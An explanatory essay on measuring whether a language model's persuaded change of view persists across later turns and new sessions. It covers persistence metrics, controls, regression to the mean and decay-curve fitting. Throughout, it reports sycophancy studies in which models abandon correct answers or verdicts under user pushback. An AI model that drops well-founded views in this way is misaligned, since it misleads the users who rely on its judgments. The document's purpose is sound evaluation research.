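# Testing whether a language model's changed view persists across later turns and new sessions

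## How a language model can hold a changed view

A language model that reads an argument for a position will often then state that position as its own, even if it stated the opposite a minute earlier. Persistence tests check whether the new view remains after the conversation has moved on, after software has replaced the conversation with a summary, or in a new session that starts with almost nothing from the old one. This matters in practice because assistants now hold long conversations and carry notes between sessions, so a view that someone argued a model into on Monday may affect its advice on Friday. It also matters in theory because whether a view lasts looks like evidence about whether the argument convinced the model or only got it to go along.

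Suppose a tester asks a model whether it agrees that a person must keep a promise even when breaking it would prevent serious harm to someone else, and the model says it does not agree. The tester then argues that a promise is worth something only if others can rely on it in hard cases, and that someone who reserves the right to decide case by case has not really promised. The tester repeats the question, and the model now agrees. After a few trivia questions, the tester asks the original question a third time.

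The repeated question is the *stance probe*, the argument is the *exposure*, and the trivia questions are *distractor turns*. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) ran trials like this in *Persuasion Propagation*, with eight unrelated exchanges before the last probe. In their printed example, the model first supports climate geoengineering research, is shown an argument that the risks outweigh the benefits, changes its answer, and still gives the new answer at the end.

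Such a trial can't be read the same way for a language model as for a person. When a person changes her mind, her brain changes too, and the trial tests whether that change lasts. Whether a chat leaves any change in a language model, or in the software around it, depends on how the system is set up, which a newcomer wouldn't be expected to know.

### Where a change can sit

A language model is a very large function that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Its *weights* are the numbers, usually billions of them, set during training. The *visible context* is all the text the model can read when it answers: the current question, the earlier turns on both sides, the developer's instructions, and any notes or summaries added by software. If the weights and the visible context stay the same, the probabilities do too,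 apart from some rounding in the hardware.

A chat feels continuous because the model rereads the transcript at every turn. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default. To continue a conversation, the developer adds the model's last reply and the user's next message to the history and sends it all again. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise calls each request to its models "independent and stateless." Both companies can also store the transcript on their own servers so that the developer sends only what is new, but the model still receives the whole transcript as input. When a developer chains replies this way, OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input.

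At the third probe about promises, the model's only record of having changed its view is the text of the conversation. That text contains a question, a "no", an argument, a "yes", some trivia and the question again, and the model computes from it what is likely to come next.

This has an odd consequence. Anthropic notes that the earlier assistant turns in a request need not have come from Claude, because the developer can write them. A tester could therefore write the conversion by hand, and hand a transcript in which the model has already agreed to a model that never agreed to anything. If the text matches to the last token, so do the probabilities. (An exact match is hard to get with recent models, which often produce a stretch of reasoning before they answer. That reasoning can travel with the transcript in encrypted form, so the visible context may hold more than a person reading the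 chat can see.)

Visible context also has a maximum size, called the context window. OpenAI lists it as 128,000 tokens for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Once a conversation exceeds the window, software has to drop or condense old turns, so an argument can be lost during the same conversation.

Besides the weights and the visible context, a change can sit in *external memory*, a file or database that software writes to in one session and reads from in another. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of such systems, describes them with a pair of equations. Leaving out the terms for goals and for feedback from the environment, they are

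$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\, R(M_t, x_t)\big), \qquad M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the message that arrives at step $t$ and $M_t$ is the content of the store at that step. The function $R$ fetches whatever seems relevant from the store, and $\pi_\theta$, the model with weights $\theta$, produces the reply $a_t$. Then $U$ updates the store, which may mean adding a note, merging it with others or deleting some. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed while $M$ changes from step to step. The store affects the model's reply only through $R$. A note saying that the assistant now thinks promises are binding has no effect unless $R$ fetches it, in which case it becomes visible context like any other text.

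An ordinary conversation always changes the visible context. It changes external memory only if the product has a memory feature that is turned on, and it does not change the weights. A company can train on conversations afterwards, but that would produce a new set of weights some time after the chat ended. OpenAI states that it does not train on data from its developer interface unless the customer consents.

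### A change in the probabilities

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, who put debates and long readings between two askings of the same question, give a definition that suits the whole subject. Let $x$ be the question, $y$ the answer, and $c$ the text that has accumulated before the question. A change of view is the move

$$p(y \mid x, \varnothing) \;\to\; p(y \mid x, c),$$

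from the probabilities of the possible answers with no earlier context to their probabilities with $c$ in front of them. The paper's term is "belief shift", though the formula itself is silent on whether the model believes anything.

The stance probe has to be a fixed question because the same $x$ appears on both sides. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put moral dilemmas to ten models in many rewordings. With extended reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to answering "no" both when asked whether it approved of a course of action and when asked whether it opposed it, at least in the answers Huang could decode. A tester who changed the verb between two probes could therefore record a reversal from that model without giving it any argument.

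With the weights $\theta$ included, the formula is $p_\theta(y \mid x, c)$. A *fresh context* is a new session that contains nothing from the earlier exchange except what the tester puts in. If the tester puts in nothing from the conversation about promises, $c$ is empty again. Neither $\theta$ nor $x$ has changed, so the probabilities return to $p_\theta(y \mid x, \varnothing)$, and the model is exactly as likely to reject the claim about promises as it was before anyone argued with it.

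A model reverts to its original view in a new session with an empty context because the earlier conversation is no longer in its input. This would happen however strong the argument was and however fully the model had been persuaded, in whatever sense that applies to a model, so it isn't evidence that the persuasion "wore off".

Experimenters already use this fact to keep one trial from affecting the next. Jeong and colleagues reinitialize their agents between trials, and Huang sent each of 1.35 million questions in a separate session.

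With a hosted model, though, the tester has to trust that the weights are the same and that nothing has carried over. Companies can change a model without changing its name, and Huang documents one such case. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which examines how models give way under pushback, reports a detectable difference in only 2 of 41 comparisons when the same prompts were re-sent a month later. But on one byte-for-byte identical re-send, Gemini 3.5 Flash's result moved by 29 percentage points in one condition, and the researchers collected that model's data again. The empty fresh context is therefore worth running, even though its answers should in theory match the starting distribution. If they clearly don't, something is probably wrong with the set-up, such as a memory feature left on or a model that the provider has updated.

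### Why one answer is not a view

The definition compares distributions, but a chat shows only a single answer. As Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains, that answer is produced by sampling. The model gives a probability for each possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again for the next one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favors likely tokens. Developers usually leave some randomness in, partly because text built only from the most likely tokens tends to be repetitive.

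A single answer is not enough even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token, because hosted models can still give different answers to the same question. Thinking Machines traces this mainly to how busy the server is. The server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round, a different order can give a different result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

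Temperature 0 has a worse problem that even a perfect machine would not fix, because it shows only the model's most probable answer. A model with a 51% probability of rejecting a claim gives the same reply as one with a 99% probability. An argument that shifts the first model by two points toward the claim flips its answer, while one that shifts the second by forty points leaves its answer unchanged.

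Random picking can also manufacture a persuasion result out of nothing. Suppose a model rejects the claim about promises with probability 0.7 and the argument has no effect whatever. If each asking is an independent draw, "no" followed by "yes" turns up in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of trials, and every one of those looks like a success. At the third probe, 70% of these apparent converts go back to "no", so that the change seems to have faded, and the other 30% seem to have kept it. (Inside one conversation the draws are not really independent, since each probe has the model's earlier answers in view. That changes the numbers without removing the problem.)

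How much this matters varies by model and by question. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations each answered questions about moral decisions in healthcare ten times per condition. The most common answer made up a median of 63% to 84% of the trials, depending on the question, and on some questions many models gave the same answer at least 80% of the time.

When a model reverts in a new session, its original distribution of answers returns, but any individual answer may still differ. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) had a model recommend a political party to each of 6,022 survey respondents, then repeated the whole process. About 15% of the respondents got a different party the second time, yet each party's share of the recommendations was practically identical. Those shares pool thousands of different people, so they are not the distribution for any one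 question, but a tester who compares individual answers from a fresh session with those from the original should expect similar mismatches.

The remedy is to estimate the distribution before and after. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) does it by counting. Ask the question $N$ times, let $f(v)$ be the number of times answer $v$ comes back, and estimate its probability as

$$p(v) = \frac{f(v)}{N}.$$

The largest of these values is the model's consistency on that question. With $N = 5$, as used there, the estimate can change only in steps of 0.2, which seems too coarse to detect anything but a large change of view.

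Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, measure a model's view more finely by estimating the probability of each possible answer. One of their examples reverses the promise question, asking whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm, on a scale from 1 to 7. Token probabilities are available for most of the models they use, so they read off the probability of each digit before and after an argument. These probabilities are not available for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they draw 20 separate answers instead. Before any argument, Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer with a probability of about 0.98, compared with roughly 0.69 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A single answer is therefore a fair guide to Sonnet 4.5's distribution but a much poorer guide to DeepSeek-V3.2's.

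### Four tests

The result of a persistence test is predictable only when the model starts with an empty context. These tests differ mainly in how much of the earlier exchange, or of material derived from it, they leave in the context.

In a distractor test, the tester adds unrelated questions before the later probe, but the model can still read the whole argument. In a topic switch, the conversation moves to another subject or task and stays there. The full transcript remains available until the new topic grows long enough to push the old one out of the context window. A summary test uses *compaction*, in which software replaces earlier turns with a shorter summary, so the model reads a condensed account of the argument and of its own agreement. A *conclusion-only prompt* keeps the least of the original argument, because it opens a fresh context that states the conclusion (a promise binds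 even when breaking it would prevent serious harm) without the reasons.

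## Defining and measuring a persistent change

Whatever a persistence test leaves in the context, it records the model's answer to the same question before the argument, right after it, and later. Jeong and colleagues classify trials by the pattern of these three answers. If A is the model's first answer and B is the position the argument supports, an A–B–B trial *persisted*, an A–B–A trial *faded*, and an A–A–A trial shows *no change*. In the promise example, a "yes" at the third probe would make the trial A–B–B.

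A model that starts with answer A can give A or B at each of two later probes, which makes four patterns, but the scheme names only three. It omits A–A–B, where the model keeps its answer right after the argument but changes it later. Jeong's percentages for the three named outcomes add up to 100 for every model and tactic, so either no trial followed this pattern or such trials were counted under another outcome. Much of A–A–B is probably chance, but a tester should still count it. Chance also produces A–B–A, where the change fades, and comparing the two counts shows how much of the fading is real.

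Scales bring further cases. Suppose the model rates its agreement from 1 to 7 and answers 2, then 6, then 4. The change has neither persisted nor faded. A natural measure is the fraction of the movement that remains,

$$G = \frac{x_3 - x_1}{x_2 - x_1},$$

where $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the three ratings. Here $G$ is (4 − 2)/(6 − 2), or one half. The fraction behaves badly when the first movement is small (ratings of 2, 3 and 5 give $G = 3$), so it is safer to average the movements over many trials first and divide afterwards.

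A model can also move away from A without adopting B. When Wang and Koch gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 arguments for a position four steps from its usual answer on a seven-point scale, the probability of the usual answer fell by about 0.35 on average, while that of the advocated position rose by 0.002. The arguments failed almost completely if B means "the position argued for", but often succeeded if it means "anything other than A". The tester has to choose a definition of B before looking at the results.

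### Three measures that can disagree

Let $N$ be the number of trials and $N_{ABB}$ the number that ran A–B–B, and likewise for the other patterns. The *persisted share* is

$$S = \frac{N_{ABB}}{N},$$

the *retention rate* is

$$R = \frac{N_{ABB}}{N_{ABB} + N_{ABA}},$$

and *net persistence* is

$$S_{\text{argument}} - S_{\text{control}},$$

where the control trials match the others in everything except the persuasive argument. The persisted share equals the share of trials that changed at the second probe multiplied by the retention rate. It therefore mixes how easily a model moves with how well it stays moved.

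Here is an invented example, with 100 trials per model and another 100 in each control.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| A–B–B | 48 | 27 |
| A–B–A | 32 | 3 |
| A–A–B | 5 | 2 |
| A–A–A | 15 | 68 |
| A–B–B in the control | 30 | 2 |
| Persisted share | 48% | 27% |
| Retention rate | 60% | 90% |
| Net persistence | 18 points | 25 points |

Model X ends up with the new view more often, so it ranks first on persisted share. Model Y changes its view far less often but almost always keeps the change, so it ranks first on retention. Y also ranks first on net persistence, because X shows a "persistent change" in 30 of 100 control trials, where nobody argued for anything. If that number had been 10, X's net persistence would have been 38 points and X would have ranked first on this measure too, even with the same answers in the argument condition.

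Someone deploying X has reason to care about the 48%, which is how often the model still gives the new view later, whatever the cause, while someone studying arguments should care about the 18 points. Jeong and colleagues use the persisted share as their measure of a model's "susceptibility" to persuasion. In one of their three models, the baseline with no persuasive tactic produced more persisted changes than any tactic did, so subtracting the baseline would make net persistence negative.

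### Other things called persistence

In Jeong's trials, the persuader stops before the last probe. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) use "persistence" to mean that a model that has given way keeps going along while the user continues to push back. They challenged models' answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly strong rebuttals and report a persistence of 78.5%. Because each later answer follows a new rebuttal, a model that would revert as soon as the user dropped the subject can score the same as one that would never revert.

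Other tests measure whether a model keeps its *original* view under repeated challenges. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study of models that grade other texts, includes a "Multi-turn Persistence" test with ten turns of challenges, and *SPINE* (2026) uses up to 25. In one setting of SYCON Bench, a test that *FIGS* (2026) describes, the user repeats the same generic disagreement word for word for five rounds. *Jagged Judges* uses "retention rate" for the share of verdicts that stay unchanged. A retention rate of 80% there means that 80% of verdicts stayed the same after the challenges, whereas under the definition above it means that 80% of *changed* views stayed changed. *FIGS* also criticizes SYCON Bench because the user never offers a good reason, so a model that ignores good reasons would look just as steady as one that resists empty pressure.

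Wang and Koch use "persistence" in yet another way. They plant a position that the model did not prefer, for instance by telling the model that this was its previous answer, and then argue for the answer it did prefer. In trials where the model had adopted the planted position, GPT-4o kept it after the counterargument 26% of the time and Qwen-2.5 kept it 86% of the time. Keeping a position after a counterargument is a harder test than keeping it through a few trivia questions, and a result on either test is weak evidence about the other.

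### Controls

The simplest control is to repeat the first probe many times before presenting the argument, so that one unusual answer isn't mistaken for the model's view. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* collected 21 answers per moral question. Even 21 identical answers don't show that the model always answers that way, because at the 95% confidence level it could still give the other answer up to 13% of the time.

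In a no-argument condition, testers ask the model the same question three times without trying to persuade it, to detect changes caused by repeating the question. In *Jagged Judges*, the graders' verdicts changed in 2 to 9% of cases, depending on the model, when the testers only repeated the question, added a random string to the instructions or reversed the order of two arguments. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is hard to persuade. Claude 4.6 Opus had the lowest rate of the nine models, at 2%, but changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* has the cleanest version of this control, in which the testers delete the user's pushback from the transcript and leave the rest unchanged, byte for byte.

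The no-argument condition doesn't show whether the reasons in the argument contributed to the change. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated two ways a user can push back on a factual answer, saying that the model is wrong and supplying another answer. Telling the models only that they were wrong almost never led them to the right answer, but supplying the right answer without reasons often did, whether or not the user also said "you are wrong". Since an argument for B nearly always mentions B, a tester who wants to credit the reasoning needs another condition that states B without giving reasons.

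A persuasive exchange also adds text and turns, and models are sensitive to both. A neutral exchange with the same number of turns and roughly the same amount of text controls for this. Jeong and colleagues used both this control and a condition with no exchange when they studied how persuasion affects later, unrelated tasks. Web research after persuasion took 34 seconds longer than after the neutral exchange, but only 13 seconds longer than with no exchange. The neutral exchange therefore sped up the work by 21 seconds, which accounts for more than half of the 34-second difference. Both comparisons are valid, but only the one with the neutral exchange holds the form of the conversation fixed.

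A model that favors whichever answer comes first can give A–A–A without holding any view. Swapping the order of the answers controls for this bias. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) therefore keeps only questions that the model gets right in both orders. For a persistence test, it seems better to keep one order within each trial and reverse it in half of the trials, so that the swap itself doesn't cause a change between probes.

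One might think that a constant lean toward some answer is harmless, since it affects all three probes equally. The trouble is that pressure can change the lean. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* asks both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, and measures the model's general readiness to say "yes" as

$$\beta = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{“wrong?”}) + P(\text{yes} \mid \text{“acceptable?”}) - 1.$$

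A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of the two questions, so its $\beta$ is zero. When a user asserted the opposite view with certainty, Claude Sonnet 4.6's $\beta$ moved 26 points toward "no". If a tester asks only one of the questions, the result includes half of that shift, about 13 points, which can add to the apparent change of view or hide part of it. Averaging over both questions cancels the shift toward "no", at least where both answers still have room to move.

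Rewording the probe can help show whether a change is only a reaction to one wording. But new wording at the third probe can itself produce a change, as a switch from "approve" to "oppose" could with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wang and Koch had a model reword 16 dilemmas in two ways each, without changing the options or the scale, and then asked five models for their views without presenting any argument. Depending on the model, the most common answer was the same under all three wordings in only 50 to 75% of the dilemmas, though the shifts were mostly small and the ranking of the dilemmas hardly changed. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which harmless formatting changes moved models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. So each trial should use one wording for all three probes, and different wordings should be compared across trials.

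The least obvious control is an argument for the view the model already holds. If arguments for A make a model abandon A, the model is reacting to being argued with, and an A–B–B pattern after an argument for B may have little to do with that argument's content. Wang and Koch include such arguments. In these trials they also remind the model of its earlier answer, and because a reminder can itself influence the answer, they run some trials with the reminder alone.

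### Fading that never happened

The retention rate has a flaw that a matched control does not fix. Suppose the argument about promises raises the probability that the model accepts the claim from 0.2 to 0.5, and the probability is still 0.5 after the trivia. For simplicity, assume each answer is an independent draw.

In about 80 of 100 trials, the model will reject the claim at the first probe, and the tester sets the other 20 aside. At the second probe, the model switches to accepting the claim in 40 of the 80. At the third probe, it still accepts the claim in 20 of those 40 and rejects it in the other 20, so the retention rate is 50%. A tester who follows only the trials that switched will report that half of the persuasion wore off during a few trivia questions.

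The argument's effect did not wear off. Of the 40 trials where the model had not accepted the claim, it accepts in 20 at the third probe, so the total is 40 acceptances at both probes. The apparent fading is *regression to the mean*. When the tester selects the trials that came out B, some of them came out that way partly by chance, and the same trials won't all come out B by chance again.

The neglected A–A–B trials are what give the game away. At the second probe the number of B answers is $N_{ABB} + N_{ABA}$, and at the third it is $N_{ABB} + N_{AAB}$. The drop between them is therefore

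$$N_{ABA} - N_{AAB}.$$

In this example the difference is 20 − 20, or zero. In the table above it is 27 for model X and 1 for model Y, so X did lose some of its change, while Y lost almost none. Readers need both the A–B–A and A–A–B results to do this subtraction.

Net persistence avoids the selection because it divides by all the trials, but it has a smaller fault, which is that it understates the argument's effect. Among the 80 trials, it is 25% with the argument minus 4% without it, or 21 points, although the argument raised the probability of accepting by 30 points. It is lower because a trial counts only if both later draws are B, and some miss by chance. Comparing the share of B answers in the two conditions at the third probe only gives the full 30 points. That comparison doesn't show whether the change was there right after the argument, so it is worth reporting both measures.

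*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* placed a model's own less frequent answer in the transcript, then had a user mildly favor its more frequent one. In nine of ten models, this raised the rate of switching to the more frequent answer by 32.5 to 76.8 points over the control. These models switched almost regardless of how the user worded the pushback, and the paper concludes that such flips mostly measure a return to the model's own distribution. A model that appears to have changed its view only because its second answer was a fluke is in much the same position, since its transcript also contains an answer it gives less often.

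The transcript also has an opposing effect, because it still contains the answer the model just gave and models tend to stay with it. When the transcript contained a verdict without a rationale and there was no pushback, the models in that paper returned to their usual answer 0.53 times as often as independent draws would predict. With a written rationale, they returned about 0.4 times as often. In the previous section's example, a useless argument seemed to produce converts, and 70% of them went back. A factor of 0.53 would lower that to about 37%, so the tester would see a 63% retention rate for an argument that did nothing. I wouldn't rely on the exact number, since those trials contained one earlier answer and a persistence trial contains two that conflict, but it shows that retention can look high even when the argument had no effect.

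Because the interface is stateless, the tester can resend the transcript as it stood right after the argument and sample the second answer as many times as needed, which is impossible with human subjects. The tester uses one batch of samples to decide which claims the argument changed and a separate batch to measure how large the change was. Chance variation in the first batch doesn't affect the second, so any fading that remains is a real change in the model's answers, not a result of selecting claims whose first samples happened to show a large change.

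### Choices, ratings and probabilities

Recording only a model's more likely answer can misstate how much of a changed view persists. Suppose the probability that a model accepts a claim rises from 0.10 to 0.60 after an argument and is 0.45 at the last probe. The tester would record "reject, accept, reject", which suggests the change faded completely, although 70% of the shift remains. If the probability instead rises from 0.10 to 0.95 and then falls to 0.55, the tester would record "reject, accept, accept", which suggests the change persisted fully, although nearly half of the shift is gone.

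The answer format can affect how the model behaves as well as how much detail the test records. *Jagged Judges* put the same items to the same models as a two-way choice and on a scale from 1 to 5, where a move of two or more points counted as a change. After one expression of mild doubt, 14% of two-way verdicts and 0.5% of scale ratings had changed. After ten turns, the figures were 27% and 12%. Two-way verdicts tended to change at once or not at all, while ratings moved gradually. Two-way verdicts also moved more often toward the stricter answer (such as "unsafe"), and ratings toward the more lenient one. A tester could therefore find that, on identical material, a change is immediate and durable in one format but slow and partial in the other.

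The answer format can also change how models rank. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, the rankings were similar across formats when a user stated an opposing opinion (correlations of 0.78 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). When the user only disputed the answer, the correlations fell to between 0.30 and 0.63.

A model's rating from 0 to 100 is text it generates rather than a measured probability, and it responds to things that have little to do with the claim. Tran tracked several measures of confidence through the same conversations about factual questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, stated confidence fell as the user went on talking, even when the model's answers were no less accurate. The probability the model assigned to the words of its answer often rose on the same turns, apparently because it was repeating itself. A third measure, the probability the model gave to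 "true" when asked whether its answer was true, barely changed when the user asked again or agreed, but fell sharply when the user persuaded the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

On a record like that, a tester using ratings would report that the view had faded, while one using answer probabilities would report that it had hardened. The fall in stated confidence was mostly confined to that one model, and confidence in a fact differs from agreement with a claim about promises. Still, I think the result rules out treating a stated 80 and a probability of 0.8 as measurements of the same quantity. It is better to choose the main format in advance, run a second one on copies of the same transcripts, and test the control in both.

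### Why claims are the unit

Trials on the same claim resemble each other, so running a model 50 times on each of 20 claims provides less evidence than 1,000 independent trials would, and the margin of error should reflect that. For example, the model may change its view easily on claims about promises but never on claims about torture. A fifty-first run on a claim about promises would then add almost no evidence about how the model would respond to an untested claim.

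A standard formula from survey statistics shows the cost. With $K$ claims, $m$ runs per claim and a correlation $\rho$ between the outcomes of two runs on the same claim, the data are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 1,000 trials are worth about 39. For a persisted share of 40%, the 95% margin of error is then about 15 points either way, where the naive calculation gives 3. More runs barely help. As $m$ grows, the value approaches $K/\rho$, so a million runs per claim would be worth 40 trials, while doubling the number of claims doubles the value.

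The usual way to respect this is to compute a result for each claim and then ask how much the average would vary with a different set of claims. For net persistence, with $s_k$ as the persisted share on claim $k$, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(s_k^{\text{argument}} - s_k^{\text{control}}\right).$$

A *bootstrap* then draws $K$ claims at random from the list, allowing repeats, and recomputes the average. It does this perhaps a thousand times to measure how much the average varies. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* resamples its moral questions this way, Wang and Koch group their errors by dilemma, and Tran does not count reruns with a new random seed as independent. Pairing the two conditions claim by claim also helps, because if the model's answers on a claim tend to change anyway, they will change in the control too, and these changes will largely cancel out.

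Repeated runs are the right unit of analysis when the question is about a single claim, such as whether a particular model still accepts a conclusion about promises ten turns after reading a particular argument for it. Fifty runs are enough to answer that question fairly well, but no number of runs with the same model and argument can show that persuasion in language models lasts in general.

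## What decay curves show

Each of these measures describes a single delay. If a model still accepts the claim about promises after eight trivia questions, that result doesn't show whether it would drop the claim after forty or keep it for the rest of the conversation. A *decay curve* plots the remaining change against the delay, so the tester needs to measure at several delays after the argument.

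### One branch for each delay

Repeating the stance probe every few turns in one conversation gives several readings but spoils the curve, because every answer stays in the transcript. By the fourth probe, the argument is further back, but the model also reads three earlier statements of its own view, and the latest is still only a few turns back.

Suppose a model would accept the claim with probability 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 at four successive delays if its context contained no earlier probes. Suppose also that when its context contains earlier answers, it repeats the latest one half the time and otherwise answers as it would without them. A tester who keeps probing the same conversation then records acceptance rates of 0.8, 0.7, 0.55 and about 0.38. The last rate is nearly twice the true one, so repeated probing makes the view seem to fade more slowly than it does.

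Repeating a question can change the shape of a decay curve even when nobody has argued for a view. *Jagged Judges* cites earlier work in which a model's distribution of answers to a repeated question shifted over the first several repetitions and then settled. A tester would expect the same pattern from a changed view that fades and then levels off.

Branching avoids both problems. The tester saves the transcript at the end of the exposure and continues a copy with a long run of distractor turns and no probes. To measure the stance after eight distractors, the tester copies this longer transcript up to the reply to the eighth, adds the stance probe, records the answer and discards the copy. The measurement after sixteen uses a separate copy, which doesn't include the earlier probe or its answer. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*. After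 each of three persuasive appeals, they asked the model the original multiple-choice question again but left that exchange out of the dialogue history.

Where the probe right after the argument is placed affects what the decay curve measures. If the probe stays in the shared transcript, every later branch includes the model's answer, and the curve measures how long the new view lasts once the model has stated it. Putting the probe in a separate branch, as the reading at delay zero, keeps that extra statement out of the later measurements. Running both versions shows how much of the persistence comes from the model having stated the view.

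The order of the distractors should also vary between trials. Otherwise, one odd question in eighth place would produce a dip there in every trial, and the dip would look like a memory effect.

### A formula with a plateau

Separate branches don't follow one trial from probe to probe, so the retention rate as defined earlier is not available when the reading at delay zero has its own branch. The tester can instead compare shares. Let $D(k)$ be the share of trials that give the new view at delay $k$, minus the same share in the control, and divide by the difference at delay zero:

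$$R(k) = \frac{D(k)}{D(0)}.$$

This is the fraction of the argument's initial effect that remains. Because it uses all the trials, regression to the mean can't lower it. A convenient formula for its shape is

$$R(k) = p + (1-p)\,e^{-k/t}.$$

The *plateau* $p$ is the fraction that never fades, and the *time constant* $t$ sets how fast the rest fades. The fading part falls to half its initial size after about $0.69t$ turns and to about 37% after $t$ turns. The curve assumes that the fading part shrinks by the same proportion every turn, but nothing about language models requires this.

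Here is an invented example for the claim about promises. In the control conversations, a neutral exchange replaces the argument, and the same distractors follow.

| Delay in distractor turns | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the claim, after the argument | 60% | 49% | 43% | 37% | 35% |
| Accepts the claim, control | 10% | 11% | 12% | 13% | 14% |
| Difference in points, $D(k)$ | 50 | 38 | 31 | 24 | 21 |
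| Fraction remaining, $R(k)$ | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

A plateau of 0.4 and a time constant of 8 turns fit these numbers. Subtracting 0.4 from the bottom row leaves 0.60, 0.36, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.02. This remainder falls to about 37% of its value from delay 0 to 8, and again from 8 to 16, as the formula requires with $t = 8$.

The control is needed because acceptance rises in the long conversations even without an argument. With the control taken into account, 42% of the effect remained after 32 turns. A tester who looked only at the top row would divide 35 by 60 and get 58%.

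Suppose the tester had measured only at eight turns and found 0.62. Very different curves pass through that point, because a single measurement gives one equation, which can't determine two unknowns.

| Curve | $p$ | $t$ | $R(8)$ | $R(32)$ | $R(64)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall to a plateau | 0.40 | 8 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Slow decay to nothing | 0 | 16.7 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Immediate drop, then level | 0.62 | close to 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

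The trials by Jeong and colleagues used a single delay of eight exchanges, so every plateau $p$ between 0 and 0.62 fits, provided that $t = 8/\ln\frac{1-p}{0.62-p}$. The trials therefore can't show whether a view is disappearing or has settled.

Testing at more delays doesn't help if they are all short. Near the start, the curve is almost a straight line that falls by $(1-p)/t$ per turn, and many pairs of $p$ and $t$ give the same slope. With a plateau of 0.4 and a time constant of 8, $R(4)$ is 0.76. With no plateau and a time constant of 13.3, it is 0.74. If the initial effect is 50 percentage points, the two curves differ by about one point at that delay, which few experiments could detect. To find a plateau, the tester needs at least one delay several times longer than $t$.

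The measurement at delay zero, $D(0)$, should use extra samples because every other point on the curve is divided by it. If $D(0)$ is too high by chance, all the later points come out too low and the view seems to fade immediately.

### What each shape suggests

If the curve is flat, with $R$ near 1 at every delay, distance and added text make little difference as long as the exchange stays in the model's context. This is evidence against *recency*, the idea that a model gives more weight to recent text. The model could be anchoring on its earlier "yes", which is still in the transcript, or the argument could keep its influence each time the model processes it. A flat curve fits both explanations equally well, but deleting parts of the transcript can distinguish them. The curve can also look flat because the experiment recorded single answers instead of probabilities.

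A gradual fall has two natural explanations, recency and *dilution*. Dilution can occur because each attention head weights the earlier tokens when the model computes the next one, and those weights add up to 1. Added text can therefore reduce the argument's share. If every token counted equally, a 300-token argument would have half the weight after 300 tokens of other text, a quarter after 900 and a tenth after 2,700. Real attention is far more selective, and a repeated question closely resembles the original one, so the true effect is probably much smaller. But a dilution curve has a long tail that keeps falling, which a tester with only a few delays could easily mistake for a plateau.

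Placing text before the argument helps distinguish recency from dilution, because it adds competition for attention without adding distance between the argument and the probe. If 3,000 tokens of trivia weaken the effect equally whether they come before or after the argument, dilution is the better explanation, while recency is the better explanation if only trivia after the argument weakens it. The tester can decide whether to count the delay in turns or in tokens by running one set of branches with short trivia and another with long trivia, then checking on which scale the two curves coincide.

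A sudden drop suggests truncation, where the software has removed the argument because the conversation outgrew the context window. The tester can easily confirm this by predicting where the drop should occur. In *SPINE*, the three small Olmo models could read only the ten most recent turns. A persistence test with that setting should show a drop when the argument leaves the window, and the drop should come later with a larger window. Averaging across trials can hide the drop. If the argument leaves the window at turn 20 in some trials and turn 40 in others, the average falls gradually between the two, which looks like slow forgetting. Aligning the trials at the moment of truncation makes the drop visible again.

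Growth, where the effect is larger at a long delay than at a short one, is harder to explain. In a single conversation with repeated probes, the most likely cause is the accumulation of the model's earlier answers. Testing each delay in a separate branch removes that cause, so growth there would suggest that the distractors are responsible. For example, a quiz about contracts might push the model toward the view that promises bind, especially once it has read an argument for that view. Repeating the test with new distractors on unrelated subjects would check this.

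Even a well-measured plateau of 0.4 can arise in more than one way. The model may keep 40% of the shift on every claim, or it may keep the full shift on 40% of the claims and lose it on the rest, where each remaining shift has the same chance of disappearing at every turn. Averaged over claims, both cases produce the same formula with the same $p$ and $t$. Measuring a separate curve for each claim distinguishes them but requires many more samples.

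A plateau can also be a balance. Suppose that at each turn the view moves a fixed fraction $a$ of the way toward some level $p$:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + a\,(p - x_k).$$

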